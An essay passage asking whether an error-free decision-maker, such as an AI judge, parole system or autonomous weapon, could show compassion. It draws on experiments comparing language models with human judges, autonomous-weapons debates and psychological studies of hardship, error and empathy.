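| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges followed the law more often under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard.

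In discussing the first experiment, Posner and Saran asked whether following the law more accurately had made the model a better judge or a worse one. The law students had done much the same as the model, and most people would agree that they were not qualified to be judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges. In the second study, he and Saran call the human judges' apparent weakness a strength, because a judge can set a strict rule aside when it would lead to a bad decision.

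### Whether the judges were compassionate

A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the results show either the judges' fallibility or their wisdom, and that these may be the same thing. The experiments support that idea less than one might hope.

In the war crimes case, sympathy did sway the judges, though only "at the margins", according to the account of Posner's lecture. This may have been bias rather than compassion, because the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed, not how much he was suffering. A judge who goes easier on a man because the file describes him warmly will presumably go harder on an equally frightened man whom it describes coldly. A better test would give some judges a dying defendant and others a healthy one, and see whether the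 dying man gets more lenient treatment even when he is unpleasant.

The judges' departures from the law in the car accident case are even harder to attribute to compassion for a party, since they did not favour the sympathetic one. Some were probably mistakes. Posner said in his lecture that human judges occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Others may have been deliberate. He and Saran point out that a standard leaves judges some discretion, and a judge may have used it to avoid a result she thought unfair. The gap between Wyoming and South Dakota fits both explanations, because a vague standard is easier both to misapply and to bend.

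The table gives another reason for caution. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout departed from the law about as often as the judges did, and nobody has attributed those departures to mercy. Judging whether a departure was wise requires looking at the reasons for it.

The results are also weak evidence about an error-free judge, because a judge can follow the law every time and still be wrong. Where the law lets judges set aside a rule that would produce an injustice, a judge who always applied the rule would make moral errors. An infallible judge would depart from the rule in such a case, so a wise departure is not evidence of fallibility. In that sense, the column's two explanations differ, since fallibility accounts for the judges' mistakes and wisdom accounts for their recognizing when the rule was wrong.

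*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) gives stronger evidence that current models lack this kind of judgment. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. In the cases they decided, a legal rule conflicted with what seemed just in the circumstances. People balanced the two. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to decide by what was just. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict what a judge would do, but remained far more rigid than people.

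A compassionate governor would not refuse release to every dying prisoner when her instructions mention the rules and grant it to every one when they mention kindness. Her decisions would then depend more on the wording of the instructions than on the men. But an error-free system would not have this fault, because it is a failure to weigh things properly.

The models' rigidity may come partly from their training data. Posner says they train on the "official story" of the law, the formal reasons judges publish, and have no access to what actually moved the judges. If a judge shortens a sentence because the defendant's baby is ill, but writes an opinion that mentions only earlier cases, a model trained on that opinion won't learn that the baby's illness was the reason.

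Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. This is generally good, as they say, because a prisoner's release should not depend on which judge is on duty. But when two decisions are both permissible, some variation is not unjust. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner would rather have a person than a language model toss the coin in the closest cases, because people could then argue about the result. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran's post about their first study, likewise recommends that AI support human judges and not try to replicate them entirely. Being able to question the judge is a reason to keep a person in the courtroom, but it does not make a judge's coin toss more merciful than a machine's.

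### The soldier in his bath

War offers some of the clearest cases in which the rules allow harshness without requiring it, because a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy soldier who is doing nothing dangerous at the time. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collects accounts by soldiers who had such a man in their sights and did not want to shoot. In the First World War, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell wrote that he had come to shoot Fascists, but that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature.

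Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill such men, so Orwell had no duty under those rules to spare the man, and he didn't break them by doing so. This looks like a pure case of mercy. Orwell had not misread the law or taken the man for a civilian. Even if he had been incapable of error, he could have seen the same man holding up his trousers and made the same choice.

Orwell could also have been wrong to spare the man, who might have picked up a rifle an hour later and killed one of Orwell's friends. Mercy towards an enemy can put other people at risk. If that risk was great enough, sparing him was a moral error, and an error-free soldier would have fired. If it was small, either choice may have been permissible. Graves's choice is harder to defend as mercy because it spared his own feelings and did nothing for the man in the bath.

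The Human Rights Watch report *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that weapons that select and attack targets without human control would lack compassion and so remove a safeguard against killing civilians. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand her fear and see that nobody there was a threat, but a machine might detect only two armed figures and a third person running towards it.

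In reply to this kind of argument, the roboticist Ronald Arkin says that machines would also lack rage and fear. Soldiers have murdered civilians to avenge dead friends and shot harmless people out of terror. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it could wait to shoot until it was sure. Arkin claims only that robots might eventually behave better than people do in battle, not that they would be perfect.

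Both arguments are mainly about preventing wrongful killing, and they lead to different predictions about machines that can fail. They don't disagree about an error-free weapon, which would correctly identify the guns as toys and not shoot the family, whether or not it felt anything for them. Compassion matters here as a protection against mistakes and cruelty, and a weapon incapable of either would not need that protection.

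The man in the bath is different, because killing him would be lawful and perhaps not wrong. An error-free weapon could kill him without making a mistake, but if it cared about him and was free to hold its fire, it could also spare him. His life might therefore depend on whether the weapon cared, even though its judgment would be perfect either way.

Human Rights Watch also warned that a dictator could use such weapons against his own people without fearing that his troops would turn on him. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, some because they see their neighbours in it. An error-free weapon would not fire either if it were designed to judge whether to obey the order. If it were designed only to aim, it could hit everyone it was ordered to hit without making an error by its designers' standard.

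## What experiments show about hardship, error and compassion

No experiment has included an error-free decision-maker, but psychologists have tested the related idea that people become more compassionate after they suffer or fail. Aristotle's account of pity and Seneca's case for mercy both draw on observations of this kind. If hardship and error reliably softened people, we might suspect that a being without weaknesses would be hard-hearted, although it might understand in some other way what people learn by suffering. There is less reason to want a judge who has suffered and erred if those experiences often harden people.

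### People who have suffered

Lim and DeSteno (2016), in *Suffering and Compassion*, surveyed 224 American adults who did small paid tasks online. They asked about empathy, compassion and hardships such as illness, violence, bereavement and disasters. Participants who reported more severe hardship described themselves as more compassionate. Those one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) above the average for severity of hardship scored, on average, about 0.36 of a standard deviation above the average for compassion. How often or how recently people had suffered did not predict their compassion.

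People can easily call themselves compassionate, so Lim and DeSteno also gave participants a chance to act on it. Each participant earned $1.50 and could donate up to $1 of it to the Red Cross. Those one standard deviation above the average for compassion gave 25 cents more than those one standard deviation below it.

In a second study, 51 students each watched a man, who was secretly working for the researchers, learn that he had to do 45 minutes of tedious puzzles. He said that he felt ill and had a doctor's appointment within the hour, but he agreed to stay. The student could then do some of the puzzles for him or leave by a private exit. Sixteen students helped. Students who felt more compassion for the man worked longer. Those one standard deviation above the average in compassion worked about four minutes longer than those one standard deviation below it.

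Hardship predicted the students' general compassion even more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.51, but the sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.75. Lim and DeSteno also point out that they could not assign hardship at random, so something else might explain the link. For example, a girl who grows up with a sick mother has a hard childhood, but she also gets years of practice at looking after someone. And since participants reported their own troubles, more compassionate people may have rated the same loss as more severe.

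*Epidemiology of compassion*, a literature review, also found a positive link between past adversity and compassion in nine of 13 tests. However, the hardships in Lim and DeSteno's questionnaire are mostly things that happen to people, not mistakes or wrongs they commit, so they concern vulnerability rather than fallibility.

Guilt is more closely related to error than hardship is. In *Guilt underlies compassion among those who have suffered adversity* (2023), Lim and DeSteno asked whether guilt helps explain the link between hardship and compassion. According to The Psychologist, 127 American adults recorded their emotions every day for three weeks, and their guilt and compassion tended to rise and fall together. Lim and DeSteno concluded that guilt connected with past hardship is the main reason people who have suffered are more compassionate.

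People often feel guilty about a hardship when they have done nothing wrong. A woman whose brother drowned may blame herself for years because she wasn't at the beach that day. If her guilt rests on a false belief that she could have saved him, an error-free being could not feel that guilt and would miss whatever kindness it produced in her. Still, a friend who cared about her would try to talk her out of the belief, even if it had made her kinder.

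### People who got through it

Hardship can also make people less compassionate, at least towards someone who copes with it badly. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, studied 54 people in Chicago who had signed up to plunge into icy water in March. They all read about Pat, who joins a plunge team but gives up after waiting in the cold and goes home. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the story either before their own plunge or within a week after it. Those who had already plunged felt less compassion for Pat than those who had not (an average of 3.54 versus 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 7) and more contempt.

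Perhaps the plunge was easier than it looked, and people who had done it knew Pat had little excuse. To test this explanation, Ruttan and colleagues used an unfamiliar and exhausting task, memorising nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. They asked 135 students to judge an employee who had become too tired to finish it. Some students judged him while still tired from the task, some a week after doing it, and some without ever having done it. In another study, 227 people with different experiences of unemployment read about a man who couldn't find work and started selling drugs.

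| The person judging | Employee's competence (0–100) | Compassion for the unemployed man (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Had never been through it | 47.4 | 4.78 |
| Was going through it | 54.3 | 5.15 |
| Had got through it | 41.9 | 4.36 |

The students who were still tired knew as much about the test as those who had taken it a week earlier, but they judged the employee more kindly, so knowledge alone cannot explain the harsher judgments. Ruttan and colleagues trace the harshness to two causes. People remember that an experience was hard but cannot bring back how it felt, so they underestimate how much it affected them. They also know that they got through it themselves. Together, these make the hardship seem easier than it was and another person's failure less excusable. In the unemployment study, people who had found work again rated unemployment as easier to overcome, which partly accounted for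 their lower compassion.

These results are compatible with Lim and DeSteno's, because the harshness seems to apply only to people who fail. Ruttan and colleagues asked 323 people about a teenager bullied by his classmates. In one version, the boy loses control and injures several students, and former victims of bullying felt less compassion for him than other participants did (4.89 against 5.43). In another, he continues to endure the bullying, and former victims felt slightly more compassion than the others (5.98 against 5.68), though that difference could be due to chance. In a third, he attacks other students because he is grieving for a sibling, and whether participants had been bullied made no clear difference to their compassion.

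The distinction matters in the parole case because the prisoner is someone who failed. Suppose the governor grew up on the same estate, with as little money and a father who drank as much, and never robbed anyone. She may understand the prisoner less well than a governor from a comfortable suburb would, because she may think that if she stayed out of trouble, he could have too. People do not seem to expect this. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent boy less, one who had overcome bullying or one with no experience of it, 99 chose the teacher who had overcome it.

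If their explanation is right, much of the harshness comes from an error, because the governor has forgotten how hard her own childhood was. An error-free system would remember a similar experience accurately, and could know how hard such a childhood is even without having been through one. In these studies, then, fallibility seems to be part of why people who have been through hardship are unkind.

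A follower of Seneca could object that the studies compare the wrong people. Seneca thought people should be merciful because they have done wrong themselves, whereas these participants had mostly succeeded where someone else failed. A participant who took the plunge and despised Pat might have been gentler if he had once turned back at the water's edge. The bullying study is a small test of this idea, because 46 participants said they had fought back against their own bullies. Fighting back made no significant difference to how they judged the boy, but Ruttan and colleagues caution that the group may have been too small to detect one. Fighting back is also not very similar to injuring several bystanders badly enough that they need a doctor. And the stakes in judging a man who won't get into a lake are much lower than in deciding whether a prisoner dies in his cell.

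### Doctors who think they have made a mistake

Doctors offer a better test of whether making serious mistakes makes people more compassionate, because their errors can kill people they are trying to help. In *Association of Perceived Medical Errors With Resident Distress and Empathy*, West, Huschka and colleagues (2006) followed 184 junior doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. Every three months, they asked the doctors whether they were concerned that they had made a major medical error, and about a third said yes at least once. Every six months, the doctors filled in the same two empathy scales that Lim and DeSteno later used. One measures concern for people in distress, which is close to compassion, and the other measures the tendency to see things from other people's point of view.

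Doctors who thought they had made an error were more exhausted and more detached from their patients at the next survey, and their odds of showing signs of depression were more than three times as high. Their empathy did not clearly change. Concern was 0.56 points lower on a 28-point scale and perspective-taking was 0.72 points lower, but either difference could be due to chance. West and colleagues describe declines in empathy, but their figures do not support that claim.

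An error might have noticeably reduced these doctors' concern for other people, but it is unlikely to have noticeably increased it, at least over the following months. The plausible effects range from a fall of 1.39 points to a rise of 0.28, and earlier researchers had suggested that a change of 1 to 1.5 points is large enough to matter. Some of the doctors may have become gentler years later, when the distress had passed. In Lim and DeSteno's online study, too, people whose hardships were more recent reported somewhat less concern.

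The link was clearer in the other direction, with each extra point on either empathy scale associated with 9 per cent lower odds of reporting an error in the next three months. If that holds across the scale, a doctor who scored five points higher than her colleague would have about 38 per cent lower odds. Doctors who care about a patient may listen more carefully and so miss less, or exhaustion may both reduce empathy and cause mistakes. West and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Their study also counts only the errors that doctors noticed and worried about, so a careless doctor who notices nothing would appear to make no errors. This might hide some of the link between low empathy and error. The study gives no sign that doctors have to become less accurate to become more compassionate.

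### One child and two

Human limits might also reduce compassion when many people need it at once, an effect psychologists call "compassion fade". In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) showed 208 students in Sweden a photograph and short description of either one or two named children facing severe hunger. On average, the students said they would give 37.7 out of 70 Swedish crowns to one child, but only 26.3 to the two together.

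The gap shrank when the researchers used real money. Another 168 students, who had just earned 70 crowns each, gave an average of 24.5 crowns to one child and 21.5 to two. This difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. The students also felt better about giving to one child. In a further study, the cheek muscles used in smiling were more active when participants looked at one child than at two.

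Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 95 samples totalling 13,259 people. People gave less help to larger groups, expected to feel less good about helping them, and thought their help would achieve less. But group size had no significant effect on their empathetic concern. A donor may care about eight children as much as she would about one, but give less because her money seems a small part of what they need.

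Bloom complains that one named person moves people more than a hundred deaths in a statistic. The evidence for this related phenomenon, the "identifiable victim effect", is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat a well-known study of the effect. The replication found no support for it. Meier's *Compassion for all* used data from the fundraising site GoFundMe and found that campaigns for larger groups raised more money. Visitors to that site see many appeals side by side, which may help them notice that one family has five people in need and another has one.

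A parole board might learn from GoFundMe that considering cases side by side might help it treat them fairly. If it reads one moving file and, separately, a list of twenty names, it may do too little for the twenty. An error-free system would not need this help, because it would never give two dying men less consideration in total than it would give either one alone without a good reason.

Hardship may correct this fault in people. The Psychologist reports that Lim and DeSteno later found that people who had suffered adversity did not lose compassion as the number of victims grew. According to the literature review, their compassion even increased with the number, and they felt more for a single victim than people with easier lives did. Lim and DeSteno think this is because people who have suffered feel more able to help. If so, one benefit of hardship is that it stops people from giving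 up too soon. A being that never misjudged how much good it could do would not need to suffer to learn that it could help.

### What people want from whoever comforts them

The evidence so far has been about people who give compassion, but the people who receive it may also care where it comes from. When Muthukumar's participants found chatbots more empathetic than health professionals, they were comparing the wording of answers. In another kind of experiment, two groups read the same sympathetic reply, but one group believes a person wrote it and the other believes a machine did. Any difference in their ratings must then come from that belief.

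Rubin and colleagues ran experiments on whether people value empathy differently when they think it comes from a human or from an AI. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, set out to repeat one of them. Zhao's reason was that people increasingly treat AI systems as companions, and that these relationships can replace relationships with other people.

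There is a good reason the belief might matter even if every word is the same. Like the governor who misses dinner to read the prisoner's file, a friend who sits up with you until two in the morning after your father's funeral gives something up, which shows that you matter to her. A chatbot that can talk to a million people at once may write exactly what your friend would have said, but its words don't show that you matter to it. On this argument, human empathy is valuable partly because the person gives something up to offer it.

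Helping others involves sacrifice because people have limited time and energy, a limit separate from fallibility. A doctor who never made a wrong diagnosis would still have only 24 hours in a day, and her patients could still be touched that she had stayed late. Compassion does not require sacrifice, though. A retired neighbour with free afternoons may enjoy visiting a sick man every day and care about him as much as a busy one would.

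Scarce attention also has a disadvantage for the prisoner. If the governor has sixty files to read in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each. If she gives his file twenty, that may mean a great deal to him, but someone else's file gets less. He might reasonably prefer a decision-maker that could read every page and telephone his sister, even if it gave up nothing to do so. Someone awaiting a decision about the rest of his life may want different things from compassion than someone who wants company after a funeral.

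Even if most people do prefer a human source, their reasons may have nothing to do with what compassion is. A collector will pay far more for a painting by Vermeer than for a copy that nobody can tell from it by eye, because he values the painting's history. His preference doesn't show whether the copy is beautiful. Similarly, a grieving person may want a human being to comfort her because she is lonely or because she distrusts technology companies, and neither reason implies that a machine could not be compassionate.

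We could learn more from the preference if people explained it by saying that a machine's reply "isn't really compassion", since how people use a word is some evidence of what it means. But they would probably say this because they believe, as many critics of artificial empathy do, that a machine does not care about anyone, rather than because the machine is too accurate.

An experiment that only changes a message's label from "human" to "AI" cannot isolate the effect of fallibility, because readers may also conclude that the writer felt nothing, gave up nothing, will not remember them tomorrow and may have invented half of what it said. Researchers would have to keep these other factors the same. They could describe two doctors who are equally fond of their patients and equally busy, but say that one has never made a mistake and never could. They could then ask which doctor's kindness a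 patient would prefer, and whether either doctor's kindness is less real. Anyone who expects patients to doubt the second doctor's compassion should be able to explain what she lacks besides mistakes.

Even that experiment would measure opinions about an imagined case. Participants lose little if they misjudge a paragraph of sympathy, but the prisoner has to live with the decision for his last five months.

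### How people judge a machine's mistakes

Fallibility may also affect how much mercy people show to whoever has erred. Turing predicted in 1947 that people would forgive mathematicians for mistakes but would not forgive a machine. *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, César Hidalgo's article in Scientific American, describes dozens of experiments in which his team later tested a similar idea with thousands of Americans. Participants read about a harmful event attributed to either a person or a machine. In one, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, an alert system fails to warn a coastal town about a tsunami.

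People were less forgiving of machines than of humans when the harm was an accident, especially if someone was physically hurt. Hidalgo's team built a statistical model of how wrong people thought each act was, based on how harmful and how intentional it seemed. Judgments of machines depended almost entirely on harm, while judgments of humans depended on harm multiplied by intention.

Suppose two acts each score 8 for harm, but one is an accident with an intention score of 1 and the other is deliberate and scores 9. Multiplying harm by intention gives 8 for the accident and 72 for the deliberate act, so people would condemn a human far more for the second. If people look only at harm, the two acts are equally bad. Hidalgo sums up the pattern by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

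He concludes that people apply different moral standards to humans and machines, rather than merely favouring their own kind. The difference may be partly reasonable, because people who think an excavator has no intentions have little besides the harm to judge it by. Judging a machine this way would be a mistake only if it had intentions, and we cannot learn from the experiments whether any machine does.

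This pattern of judgment could be unfair to an error-free parole system. Suppose the system estimates the risk correctly and releases the dying prisoner, who then stabs a neighbour. If a governor had made the same decision, people might ask what she knew and what she was trying to do for him. If they judge the system by the outcome, they will call the release an error. The minister responsible might then order the system to keep every dying prisoner in his cell, because detaining someone who would have harmed no one attracts little public criticism.

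Hidalgo's participants gave little weight to what a machine seemed to intend. People who judge machines this way might also overlook compassion in a machine that had it, since caring about the prisoner depends partly on what one is trying to do for him. Hidalgo's experiments measured blame, so they do not show whether people would be equally indifferent to a machine's good intentions. But a compassionate system might have to produce good results for a long time before anyone asked whether it meant well.

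People also forgive selectively. Hidalgo describes a study in which people read about a student who threw a glass bottle at a protest. They judged him more harshly when he belonged to a political movement they opposed. The difference disappeared for offences with no political meaning, such as drunk driving. The participants were presumably as capable of losing their tempers at a protest as he was, but this did not make them lenient towards an opponent.
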